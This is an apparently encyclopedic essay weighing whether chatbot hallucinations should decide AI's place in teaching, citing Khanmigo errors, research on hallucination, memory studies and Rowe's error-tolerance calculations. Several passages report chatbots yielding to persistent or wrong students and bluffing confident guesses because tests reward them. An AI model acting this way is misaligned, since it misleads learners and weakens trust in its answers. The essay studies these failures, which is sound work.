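# Should factual accuracy decide whether AI chatbots are useful for teaching?

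## What the dispute is about

An AI chatbot answers typed questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. Students use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for homework and revision. Companies and teachers also build chatbots specifically for teaching, which explain a topic, set problems and comment on a student's attempts. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 95% of full-time undergraduates in the UK reported using AI tools in 2026. Both kinds of chatbot sometimes produce *hallucinations*, which are fluent, confident statements that are false or made up. Educators disagree about how much those falsehoods should count in deciding whether chatbots belong in teaching.

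In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the education reporter Jill Barshay describes trying out Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the nonprofit Khan Academy. Khanmigo rejected Barshay's answer to a basic high-school algebra problem with negative exponents. Barshay knew the answer was right but had to type it three times before the chatbot agreed.

Barshay's own reaction was that "errors matter". Children could memorise a wrong solution and find it hard to unlearn, or come away more confused than before.

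Other educators are less troubled by such failures. Rachel Dzombak, a professor of design and innovation at Carnegie Mellon University, told Prothero (2025), in *AI Makes Stuff Up. So How Can Teachers Use It in Instruction?*, that wrong answers come from the same quality that makes the models good at brainstorming. She advised teachers to use them for tasks with no single right answer. By that standard, an algebra exercise is a poor task for a chatbot. A bolder view is that a student who catches the mistake has practised critical thinking. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) mentions that possibility, though its designers still tried to minimise false feedback.

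Another question is what the student would have gained if Khanmigo had been right, and Barshay's later columns come closer to addressing it. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reported a large study in which access to Khanmigo did not improve maths performance beyond what Khan Academy's practice exercises achieved alone. Six weeks later, *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) described an AI assistant that undermined college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

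### Why language models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace falsehoods to both stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text which strings of words are likely. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little information to learn it from, yet a question about it still calls for a date. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

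Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. A model that seldom produced falsehoods would therefore also sort well, but nothing sorts well where facts follow no pattern. Leaving aside some correction terms, the error rate in producing statements is at least twice the error rate in sorting them. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

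Algebra follows rules, so wrong answers there have a different cause. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that fits the task badly. One model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably in part because language models process text in chunks of several letters. A related model that spells the word out step by step before answering gets it right. The Spokesman-Review's *In classrooms, teachers put AI tutoring bots to the test* reports a similar mistake from 2023, when Khanmigo said that "mathematician" has fourteen letters, eight of them consonants. The word has thirteen letters, seven of them consonants.

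After pretraining, developers train the model further to give useful answers and fewer false ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make confident guesses after this stage because of how developers score them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Students have the same incentive to bluff in exams scored this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

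One proposal is to announce a confidence threshold and penalise mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9, on average. This is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.9, so "I don't know" scores better when *p* is lower.

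Human preferences add to the problem because developers commonly tune models on people's ratings of answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them. This may matter for tutoring, since a chatbot that gives in to persistent students will sometimes agree with one who is wrong.

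Researchers disagree about whether developers could ever eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof that no language model can avoid them on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system could avoid them by looking up a fixed list of questions in a database, doing sums on a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Much of this disagreement depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. Villis (2026), a school technology director, also objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests to students that the program perceives things, and would rather teachers spoke of data gaps and statistical uncertainty.

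### Errors about the subject and errors about the student

Khanmigo made a *factual error*, a wrong statement about the subject, when it miscounted consonants. Wrong steps in a worked solution are also factual errors. Khanmigo made a *diagnostic error*, a wrong judgement about the student's work, when it rejected Barshay's algebra. The distinction matters because a chatbot can solve a problem correctly and still misjudge a student's solution to it.

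Apostolakis and colleagues produced a present-day version of Barshay's experience. They gave thirteen models engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. They then showed each model a correct student solution, with a message in which the student insisted that it was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On problems that a model had itself solved, it rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers never asked about the same correct work in neutral words, so the figures may combine deference to the student with a general tendency to find fault.

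Having the right answer does not prevent such misjudgements either. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied a mock statistics exam in Munich in which GPT-4 was given the lecturers' solutions and commented on students' answers. Students had to explain what a regression coefficient of 0.3021 meant for household income and holiday spending. In ten cases GPT-4 rejected a student's correct answer that each extra euro of income went with 0.3021 euros more spending, very likely because the lecturers' solution gave "30 cents". Elsewhere in the exam GPT-4 made a factual error, confusing ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. Herklotz and colleagues expected most students to notice the error over cents quickly, and worried more about convincing explanations of the wrong concept.

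A chatbot can also miss a student's mistake. A student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method, and a chatbot that checks only the answer will mark the work correct. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) found this weakness in models that analysed real students' responses. The more capable model still had it, but to a lesser degree.

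Factual errors and misjudgements of a student's work sometimes overlap. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, classify the failures of chatbots that teachers had set up themselves, listing "missed error" and "false error" as diagnostic. But they count a chatbot's approval of a wrong derivative as factual, although it is equally a misjudgement of the student's work. The distinction matters to people who build tutors because the two kinds of error need different repairs. Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* describes work on Khanmigo's handling of mathematical symbols, which should reduce factual errors. Khan Academy's *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* describes an instruction meant to reduce misjudgements, which tells the tutor to write out the ways the student might have reached the answer before it replies.

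### Accuracy as a minimum and as the main measure

Accuracy can be treated as a minimum that a chatbot must meet or as the main measure of its educational value. Much of the argument about chatbots goes wrong because people do not say which they mean. Suppose a school will accept at most five wrong replies in a hundred, and tool A gives one while tool B gives three. If accuracy is a minimum, both tools pass, and the school chooses between them on other grounds, such as how much students learn. If accuracy is the main measure, A is the better tool and the school does not need to compare anything else.

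Khan Academy treats its maths error rate roughly as a minimum standard. Its staff adopt a change to Khanmigo only if the estimated chance of improvement on some other measure is above 95% and several safety checks, including the maths error rate, show no harm. This guards against a rise in errors but doesn't establish what rate would be acceptable. Apostolakis and colleagues likewise present their test as a way to identify models reliable enough for further study in classrooms. Herklotz and colleagues instead aim to weigh accuracy and instructional value equally.

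The choice matters because a chatbot can be accurate without teaching well. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment on 1 December 2026, summarises a study that found AI maths teaching largely accurate but less effective than one-on-one human tuition. That result is unsurprising to anyone who treats accuracy as a minimum, but anyone who treats it as the main measure has to attribute the gap to the remaining errors or concede that something else explains it. Liu and colleagues found a related pattern in 900 real conversations, where chatbots skipped teacher-required steps far more often than they gave incorrect content.

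### Three views

On the *accuracy-first view*, a chatbot's error rate should decide whether schools use it for teaching. Schools would reject a chatbot that misinforms learners too often, whatever else it does well.

People who hold the *thinking-first view* judge a chatbot by whether it helps students learn to reason. They tolerate its errors or have students check and correct them.

On the *effort-first view*, the main danger is that the chatbot does the student's thinking. Correct answers don't prevent this, and may make students more tempted to let it think for them.

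Thinking-first and effort-first educators can sound alike because both deny that the error rate should settle the matter, but they do so for opposite purposes. Thinking-first educators defend chatbots and argue that mistakes do not justify excluding them. Effort-first educators oppose chatbots, or at least the usual way of using them, even when the answers are correct. If a model made half as many mistakes as its predecessor, the improvement would matter a great deal to someone with an accuracy-first view, but it would do little to change the mind of a thinking-first defender or an effort-first critic.

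Few people hold only one of these views. In a column on Khanmigo, Barshay discusses errors first and later writes that the big question is whether ChatGPT's solutions help students learn better than traditional teaching does. Public warnings also tend to combine the complaints. For example, one sentence in The New York Times' *The lesson of AI literacy class* covers made-up information, cheating and the erosion of critical thinking. More accurate models would help with the made-up information but might not affect cheating or the erosion of critical thinking.

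### Chatbot errors as teaching material

Some schools have started to use AI errors in their teaching. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report from August, describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, runs AI for Education, an organisation that helps schools write AI policies. She asked an AI tool for a map of the world and projected the result. Mali appeared as "Mail" and Egypt as "Sopth", Libya was labelled "Africa", and dozens of other names were misspelled or gibberish. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to any teacher who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

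The Charleston district, which has 50,000 students, planned to follow the session with a course for its middle and high schoolers. The course uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to show that the reply may cite studies that do not exist. Ray Knauer, a high-school teacher who attended the summer training, intended to have a research class discuss examples of hallucination and bias.

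Charleston is part of a wider movement for "AI literacy", a term with no settled definition that usually covers how AI tools work, how to use them and when not to. Gecker and Bynum report that 37 US states have issued AI guidance for schools, though South Carolina has not. In Utah, the state's AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's public school teachers, and the basic syllabus covers hallucinations. The Star (2026) describes lessons in which students prompt a chatbot and then examine the information it produces. A teacher writing in Education Week (2026) saw students become less awed by AI and stop believing that it saves time once they had to check its output themselves.

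A school can teach these lessons without adopting any of the three views. A thinking-first teacher can value them as practice in reasoning, and an accuracy-first teacher can value them as a warning. They also teach students about chatbots, which is different from having a chatbot teach algebra. Bickerstaff chose the map because its faults are obvious to anyone who knows roughly where Egypt is. But when Khanmigo rejects a student's correct answer, there may be nobody with the student who already knows the chatbot is wrong.

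## The case that accuracy should decide

Students don't yet know the subject, so they have trouble telling a false explanation from a true one. A chatbot makes this harder because it presents both in the same confident tone. Some students will believe the false explanation, and someone will later have to correct that belief as well as teach the true one. If a teacher's first duty is to avoid leaving students with false beliefs about the subject, a chatbot that makes frequent errors fails in that duty, whatever else it does well. Different critics make different parts of this argument, and they disagree about what schools should do.

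### Whether learners can spot the errors

Hal Abelson, a professor at MIT, tells students to doubt anything from a chatbot that "sounds fishy". In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* (2024), Sam Wineburg and Nadav Ziv reply that students are "in the least position to know" what sounds fishy. Wineburg and Ziv belong to the Digital Inquiry Group, a former Stanford research group that writes lessons on history and on judging online sources. One of them asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, the skirmish that opened the American Revolution. According to the chatbot, an unknown British soldier started the fighting and two or three British soldiers died. In fact nobody knows who fired first and no British soldier died, but only a reader who already knew the history would notice either mistake.

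Dubé, a professor of educational technology, makes the point more strongly in *In Education* (2026), writing that learners are "by definition" unable to tell when a language model is wrong. That goes too far, because a student who can't solve an equation can often check a proposed solution by putting the number back into it. A student can't check how many soldiers died at Lexington this way, so the claim is stronger for history than for algebra.

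Students can also look things up. Wineburg and Ziv want them to leave the chatbot and search the wider web, as professional fact-checkers do when they come across an unfamiliar site. They recommend Wikipedia, which requires sources for its claims and keeps a public record of editors' arguments about the evidence. But Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies young people's use of media, found that only a quarter of teenagers had ever had a class discussion about judging whether AI information is accurate. Wineburg, quoted on the Digital Inquiry Group's website, sees "no indication" that students have the skills to check a chatbot's answer.

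Dubé doubts that lessons would solve the problem, because people stop checking when it takes too much effort, and asks what use a resource is if every sentence needs checking. The remaining claim, weaker than "by definition", is that students working alone will miss many of the errors. Experiments that expose learners to chatbot errors can test this.

### Confidence as a bad example

Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* ("I don't know"), compare chatbots to students "who don't do the reading and raise their hand anyway". They start from Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers' tests reward guessing, and they ask teachers whether a tool models the thinking they want to teach. Historians begin with a document's author, date and purpose before they decide what to believe, but a chatbot's answer may come with no source. In a pilot study, their group asked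 students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and some students praised how thorough it was.

Wineburg and Ziv returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* (2026), a column on four things that students don't understand about AI. A week later, IslamOnline published *4 أمور لا يفهمها طلابك عن الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which appears to be an Arabic version. Its four points are that chatbots are not experts on everything, that a first answer is only a draft, that the same question can produce different answers, and that uncertainty is a reason to keep investigating. Many students stop investigating when they encounter uncertainty.

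This complaint also applies to correct answers, since one given with no source and no sign of doubt would set the same bad example. It also affects how a school should count errors. Suppose tool A answers a hundred questions and gets five wrong. Tool B answers eighty, gets two wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other twenty. A gives 95 right answers and B only 78, but B would be the better tool by Wineburg and Ziv's argument, because it gives students fewer false answers and shows them that admitting ignorance is normal.

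Confident errors may also do the most harm to students who are already struggling. *Where LLMs Fail* (Choi and Smith, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were more likely to respond correctly when a student had mentioned the right answer, and less likely when the student had proposed a wrong one. Suppose a chatbot misleads students after 2% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. A student who is right nine times in ten would get a misleading reply 3.8% of the time, while one who is right four times in ten would get one 12.8% of the time. A single error rate would hide that difference, and the weaker student is probably also less able to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

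### Riley's complaint about missing data

Benjamin Riley runs Cognitive Resonance, a venture that explains how human thinking differs from generative AI. His April 2024 essay in Education Next, *Generative AI in Education*, describes an algebra session with the AI tutor Khanmigo. In the problem he was solving, a pen and a crayon together cost $2.50, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If the pen costs *P* dollars, then *P* + (*P* − 2) = 2.50, so 2*P* = 4.50 and the pen costs $2.25. Riley simplified the equation correctly, but Khanmigo kept hinting that he had made a mistake. *Benjamin Riley* (Toppo, 2024), an interview about the essay, adds that Khanmigo eventually asked him to rethink whether 2 + 2.5 equals 4.5.

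Riley calls this "anti-learning", because the chatbot corrects errors that students have not made. Riley attributes it to language models' lack of a theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking. Teachers use this ability to guess which misconception lies behind a wrong answer, whereas a language model only predicts text. Whatever the right explanation, Apostolakis and colleagues' engineering test showed that some models no longer make these diagnostic errors often.

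Riley's complaint about the lack of evidence has held up better. Riley expected AI enthusiasts to dismiss the crayon conversation as cherry-picked, and replied that both sides were "arguing in the dark" because "we lack good data on how often these errors occur". When Toppo asked about error rates, Riley said that mistakes had been frequent in personal use of Khanmigo, but that nobody knew how often seventh-graders encountered them while learning an idea for the first time. Khan Academy answered a query from Toppo with links to two blog posts. One conceded that Khanmigo "occasionally makes mistakes, which we expected", a statement that gives no error rate. Khan Academy also pointed out that Khanmigo now used a calculator for numerical problems.

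Companies often advise teachers to double-check what a chatbot produces. Riley responded, "who has the time?" Reading every reply to every student would add a lot to a teacher's workload. Riley also loosely compared chatbots to medicines, which companies may not release before investigating them.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever promotes the tool, so an unknown error rate counts against using it. That is a good reason for delay but a weaker one for permanent exclusion, since researchers can collect the data. They have since measured chatbots' errors on several fixed sets of problems, though these results don't show how often a seventh-grader meets an error at home. Riley also wrote in 2024 that there was "zero rigorous evidence" that the tools improved learning at scale. *Want Students to Think With AI?* (Kentz, 2026) describes the large Khanmigo trial, which has since supplied rigorous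 evidence, but not of a benefit from the chatbot itself.

### How false facts stick

Research on memory supports the worry about unlearning. The psychologists Elizabeth Marsh, Henry Roediger, Lisa Fazio and their colleagues had people read short stories that contained false statements. Readers later gave some of those falsehoods as answers to general-knowledge questions, including some they had answered correctly before reading. Roediger and Marsh also found that students who picked a wrong option on a multiple-choice test sometimes repeated it on a later test that offered no options.

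The stories suggest that people can learn false facts even from fiction, which they know may contain inventions and which has less authority than a tutor. The multiple-choice results are less discouraging because taking the first test improved students' later scores overall. An exercise that teaches some falsehoods can therefore still do more good than harm.

*Fake science* reports experiments on false explanations. Participants watched a performer who seemed to use psychological methods, such as reading tiny facial expressions, to work out which hand held a coin. The methods were fake. Before the demonstration, the average participant was unsure whether such methods worked. Afterwards participants believed in them more, both for finding the coin and for reading people's thoughts in other situations. Earlier experiments that presented similar feats as psychic powers had not increased belief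 in the paranormal. A false explanation may therefore be more persuasive when it sounds like ordinary science, as a chatbot's wrong explanation usually does. But the participants also saw the trick succeed, which looks like stronger proof than a paragraph of text.

Knowing the rules may not protect young children from misleading suggestions. In *Children's suggestibility for neutral arbitrary actions in the context of norm violations*, Vaporova and Zmyj (2023) taught 32 children aged five and six the rules for four simple actions. The children then watched an adult on television perform those actions, breaking part of each rule, and four unfamiliar ones. Suggestive questions afterwards made false memories more likely, and the children did no better on the actions whose rules they had learned. With so few children, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from knowing the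 rules.

*Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, describes a classic experiment in which people saw a simulated car accident at a stop sign. Some then heard a question that mentioned a "yield" sign, and many of them later reported confidently that they had seen one. Psychologists disagree about why. The false version may overwrite the true one, both may stay in memory with the false one easier to recall, or people may remember both but confuse where each came from. If both versions survive, a correction competes with the false belief but doesn't remove it. This fits research on the *continued influence effect*, in which people who have read and understood a correction often keep using the original falsehood in their reasoning.

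Corrections can still work well under good conditions. *Unringing the bell* describes a study by Oeberst and colleagues, who used repeated interviews to implant false childhood memories and then tried to reverse them. They reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story and explained how people reconstruct the past. This undid many of the false memories.

Most of these experiments concern events that people saw or lived through, so they are only a rough guide to how students learn chemistry or grammar. But they make it plausible that students will keep believing some chatbot errors after the conversation ends. Oeberst and colleagues also knew which memories were false, whereas a student who learns a wrong rule from a chatbot at home may never meet anyone who knows about the mistake.

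### The comparison with teachers and textbooks

Teachers misremember dates and make mistakes on the board, and textbooks contain misprints and outdated claims. A school that demanded no errors could use neither. The critics therefore need to show how chatbots compare, but none of them gives an error rate for human teachers.

The comparison should also consider how many errors are corrected. In an invented example, a teacher makes four errors in a hundred statements and three-quarters are corrected, leaving one. A chatbot makes only two, but just a quarter are corrected, leaving one and a half on average. The chatbot is more accurate than the teacher but could still leave students with more false beliefs.

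A chatbot's mistakes are probably less likely to be corrected than a teacher's or a textbook's. When a teacher makes a mistake in front of thirty students, one of them may object. A textbook mistake appears in every copy, so a teacher who finds it can warn each new class. A chatbot may give one student a wrong answer and the next student the right one, so one student's discovery doesn't protect the others. The teacher may not see the mistake either. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of a student's reasoning now happens in a chat that the teacher does not see. Errors that reach a teacher first are easier to stop. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna reports that a chatbot recommended a video game made of square blocks for a geometry lesson on circles, a suggestion that a teacher can ignore.

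In *Our Children Deserve Real Teachers*, Snow (2025), a historian of labour and automation, thinks chatbots differ from teachers and textbooks in more than the number of corrections. Snow asked a chatbot version of Benjamin Franklin about slavery. It cited Franklin's 1754 plan for two western colonies as an abolitionist work from later in his life, inspired by the abolitionist Olaudah Equiano. Equiano was nine in 1754, and the plan doesn't argue against slavery. Snow argues that teachers and textbook writers use expert judgement about what is true, and that teachers discuss what to teach with colleagues and parents. A chatbot's users can change their prompts but not the model.

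Some features of chatbots help with correction, though. An error in a private chat misleads one student, while a teacher's uncorrected error can mislead a whole class. Chats, unlike most spoken explanations, leave a written record, and EdSurge describes teachers reading what students type to AI. Developers can also fix a fault for every user at once, as Khan Academy tried to do by adding the calculator. Privacy and inconsistency make chatbot errors harder to correct at present, but schools and developers can reduce both problems, so I would not call the difference between chatbot errors and teacher errors a difference in kind.

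The right comparison also depends on what the chatbot replaces. If it replaces a lesson, a school should compare it with the teacher. But a student stuck on homework in the evening may have no teacher to ask, and could otherwise search the web or give up. Even during lessons, EdSurge points out, a teacher with a full classroom catches only a fraction of the reasoning behind students' answers. A chatbot with a given error rate could be a poor substitute for a teacher and still be better than no help.

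### A minimum standard or a ban

None of these critics names an acceptable error rate. Dubé comes closest to asking for a minimum standard, wanting governments to regulate AI products for education and schools to demand much better products or stop using them. As evidence that current products fall short, Dubé cites a 45% error rate for news and a rise in hallucination rates from 16% to 48% as models became more powerful. Neither figure measures tutoring, and the models have changed quickly. Dubé also asked ChatGPT to write a false paragraph about two theories of learning and to state its confidence in each sentence. The ratings were all above 90%, but ChatGPT may have made them up too, because Dubé had asked for falsehoods.

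Wineburg and Ziv call for caution rather than a ban or a numerical standard, and compare much current AI instruction to putting students in a racing car before they have a licence. They also think a chatbot can be a powerful way to find context, as long as students know how fallible it is and ask it for sources. They cite Mike Caulfield, an expert on information, who has shown that asking for the evidence for and against a claim can produce much better answers than asking for a verdict. Choi and Smith say outright that their list of failures is not an argument against AI in education.

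Another possibility is to set the standard for accuracy according to how the chatbot is used. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a chatbot for exploring civil rights archives. Its designers accept that history instructors would rightly reject a chatbot as the main interpreter of the documents, but argue that it can still help students find documents that are hard to locate with an archive's own search tools. If the chatbot links each response to its sources, as they recommend, students can read the originals instead of relying on its summary.

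Snow wants AI out of classroom teaching altogether, except in classes where interested students study how language models work. A lower error rate would not change Snow's mind. Snow argues that a model trained on perfect data would still produce made-up claims, and that it is right only "by accident". This is close to the philosophers' argument that chatbot output is "bullshit" even when true. Snow's position is stricter than the accuracy-first view requires, since someone who objects only to frequent errors should accept a chatbot once its errors become rare enough.

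Riley's position hardened during 2024. In the April essay, Riley asked schools to slow down. By July, in *AI is not doomed to fail in education*, Riley (2024) opposed using language models as tutors for children at present, "and probably not ever", but accepted that they could be useful for other purposes. This was partly because Riley thought a tool that can't tell true from false shouldn't teach children, but Riley also objected to letting students automate the hard work of writing.

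That second objection dominates a later guide by Riley, NEPC's *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI Is Inevitable” in Education*. Its case begins with research on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI system's judgement as their own. It also cites a Stanford review that found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Only one of the guide's ten suggestions for answering enthusiasts mentions wrong answers from a tutor. It concerns Alpha School, a private school company that relies heavily on AI. An internal company document said the chatbot gave "convincing yet flawed justifications" for incorrect answers and confirmed a wrong option as correct despite repeated queries.

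## The case that learning to think matters more than correct answers

A teacher can agree that chatbots make confident mistakes, and that students miss many of them, and still want students to use chatbots. This position is reasonable if school is mainly for learning to reason, and the philosopher Harvey Siegel is among those who treat critical thinking as a basic aim of education. A student who can test claims can later replace a fact that is wrong or out of date, which is hard for a student who has only memorized correct facts.

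Dzombak, the design professor who recommends chatbots for brainstorming, told Prothero about a colleague's finding that the average engineering undergraduate completes 3,000 problem sets with a single right answer. Dzombak thinks employers most need creativity, comfort with ambiguity and the ability to solve complex problems. Microsoft (2025) makes a milder point in a report for educators, which says that people who build AI systems concentrate on technical faults such as bias and inaccuracy, while educators also worry about critical thinking, inequality and students' social development. Those concerns are a reason to measure other effects alongside accuracy.

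The case for putting thinking first combines three claims. The first is that errors are tolerable, because practice, classmates and teachers correct them. The second is that errors are useful, because checking them trains judgement. The third is that a flawed tutor that students use does more good than a perfect one they ignore. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

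Michael Rowe, a health professions educator at the University of Lincoln, gives the fullest statement of all three. He first made the case confidently in an early essay, then more cautiously with Lambert Schuwirth in *Research companion notes (2026-04-12)* (Rowe and Schuwirth, 2026), which comes with notes on the argument's weaknesses.

### Why errors might be tolerable

Rowe thinks critics hold chatbots to a standard meant for programs like those that read X-rays. An X-ray program condenses a lot of data into one conclusion, and a doctor may act on it before anyone finds a mistake. A chatbot tutor turns a short question into a long explanation, which the student is supposed to examine, and there is usually time to correct mistakes. Rowe would therefore ask for more than 95% accuracy from the X-ray program but accept 85% to 90% from the tutor.

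Suppose a chatbot teaches a student that a negative exponent makes a number negative, so that 2⁻¹ is −2. The student uses the rule for homework and gets answers that don't match those in the back of the book. A classmate says 2⁻¹ is a half. If the student still believes the rule at the end of the unit, a test will probably reveal the mistake to the teacher. According to Rowe's early essay, 40% to 60% of the misconceptions that wrong teaching creates survive a week, 25% to 35% survive practice and homework, 20% to 25% survive discussion with classmates, and 15% to 20% remain at the end of the unit. These figures would be valuable, but the essay gives no references for them.

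The general idea has some independent support. *Erring on the Side of Caution* (Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2024) describes a finding that people are more likely to correct errors they were confident about than errors they were unsure of. A student who firmly believes a chatbot's false rule may therefore remember the correction well, if one comes. Rowe and Schuwirth also cite a trial in which students who used a chatbot seeded with misconceptions did no worse on those topics by the end of term than students who didn't use it.

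All these checks have to be independent of the chatbot. If a chatbot teaches a rule wrongly and also sets and marks the exercises, practice may only reinforce the mistake. Questioning the chatbot is not a reliable check either, because chatbots tend to agree with the user, whereas a teacher who is challenged has to defend the claim or withdraw it. In Rowe and Schuwirth's example, a nursing student who tells a chatbot that the maximum dose of paracetamol is 6 grams a day may get agreement, although the usual limit for adults is 4 grams. They add that in one medical study, simple instructions, such as telling the chatbot it may reject illogical requests, substantially reduced this kind of agreement.

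They also think that the harm depends on the chatbot's role. If it suggests that a student consider whether a patient's kidney function affects the dose, the student still has to think, even if the suggestion is poor, whereas a student who is given a dose may just write it down. This seems right, but it only helps when developers have built the chatbot to question students.

Rowe and Schuwirth accept that nobody has measured whether students unlearn chatbot errors as readily as errors from teachers and textbooks, and they call this the most significant empirical gap in their argument. They also argue that drug doses and other safety-critical facts should meet the 95% standard, while 85% to 90% may be enough for help with concepts. But their own worked example, a tutor for drug-dosing calculations that is right 87% of the time, would not meet the 95% standard.

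### Rowe's mathematics example

Rowe's formula multiplies the share of students who use a tutor by its average effect on those who do. The early essay applies it to mathematics. Students start with an average mastery of 65%. The tutor is right 87% of the time, 70% of students use it regularly, correct help is worth 15 percentage points, and 20% of errors persist. The calculation has three steps:

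- Gain from correct help: 0.87 × 0.70 × 15 = 9.1 points
- Loss from errors that persist: 0.13 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 100 = 1.8 points
- Net gain: (9.1 − 1.8) × 1.15 = 8.4 points

The factor of 1.15 represents the extra practice that students do when they have a tutor. Average mastery therefore rises to 73.4%.

The 100 in the second step is the number of points a student loses when an error persists, while correct help adds only 15. This weighting counts heavily against the tutor, so Rowe hasn't understated the harm of errors. But the model is too simple, because it treats a student's whole experience as either right or wrong, when a real student gets a mixture of both.

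The general formula also subtracts students' present attainment. Applied literally, it would take 65 points away from a 15-point improvement and make almost any tutor look very harmful. The mathematics example sensibly leaves the subtraction out.

Rowe then changes the assumptions to see whether the tutor still helps. The results don't follow from the calculation above:

| Change to the example | Gain in Rowe's essay | Gain from the calculation |
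|---|---|---|
| Extra-practice factor of 1.05 | 6.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 35% of errors persist | 6.2 points | 6.8 points |
| 50% of students use the tutor | 4.8 points | 6.0 points |
| All three changes together | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |

Rowe's figures are all too low, so correcting them helps the argument. The inputs are a bigger problem, because the essay attributes its accuracy and usage figures to pilot projects it doesn't name and takes the extra-practice factor from 47 studies it doesn't list. The example is best read as an illustration of how the quantities interact, not as evidence that a tutor with a 13% error rate raises mastery by 8 points.

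### How many errors a tutor could make

The same calculation shows how inaccurate a tutor could be before it did more harm than good. Call the error rate *E* and the share of errors that persist *p*. The tutor breaks even when the gain from correct help equals the loss from errors:

(1 − *E*) × 15 = *E* × 100*p*

which gives

*E* = 15 / (15 + 100*p*)

With Rowe's *p* of 0.20, the tutor could be wrong 43% of the time before students were worse off on average. The limit falls to 30% if *p* is 0.35, and to 15% if *p* is 0.85, which is what a school would get if students noticed only 15 errors in every hundred and nothing else corrected the rest. Nobody has measured *p* properly for chatbots, so the tolerable error rate could be 43% or 15%.

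The example tutor's 13% error rate is just below the limit even if every error persists. But at a *p* of 0.85, the tutor's net gain is only 1.6 points, compared with 8.4 in Rowe's version.

The 15-point gain matters as much as *p*. If correct help were worth only 5 points and 35% of errors persisted, the limit would be 12.5%, and the same tutor would do slight harm. If correct help were worth nothing, a school couldn't justify any lasting errors. This is possible, because Rowe and Schuwirth cite a semester-long trial of an AI tutor that found no significant difference in achievement, as well as a physics trial with clear gains. An accuracy-first critic and a thinking-first defender could therefore agree on the error rate and how many errors persist, but still disagree because they expect different benefits from correct help.

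The break-even formula doesn't include the share of students who use the tutor, because usage multiplies the gains and the losses equally. Wider use makes a good tutor more valuable, but it increases the net harm if the tutor does the average user more harm than good.

### A flawed tutor that students use

Once a tutor does more good than harm, popularity becomes a strong argument in its favour. The notes published with Rowe and Schuwirth's essay compare tutors to vaccines. A vaccine that everyone takes and that protects 70% of them will protect more people than one that works 99% of the time but reaches only a tenth of the population. The notes credit the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose with the idea that small benefits for many people can add up to more than large benefits for a few.

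Rowe's main comparison is between a tutor that is 90% accurate and used by 70% of students, and one that is 99% accurate and used by 10%. With the values from the mathematics example, and without the extra-practice factor, the popular tutor raises average mastery by about 8 points and the more accurate one by about 1.5. The popular tutor would still produce the larger gain if every error persisted.

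This result depends heavily on the assumption that 70% of students use the less accurate tutor and only 10% use the more accurate one. Each student who uses the more accurate tutor gains 14.7 points, compared with 11.5 for the other, so it would catch up if 55% of students used it. The notes suggest that the argument would become "trivially true" if a school made use compulsory. But if the school were choosing between these two tutors, compulsory use would make the argument false, because every student would use whichever tutor the school picked, and the more accurate one would produce larger gains.

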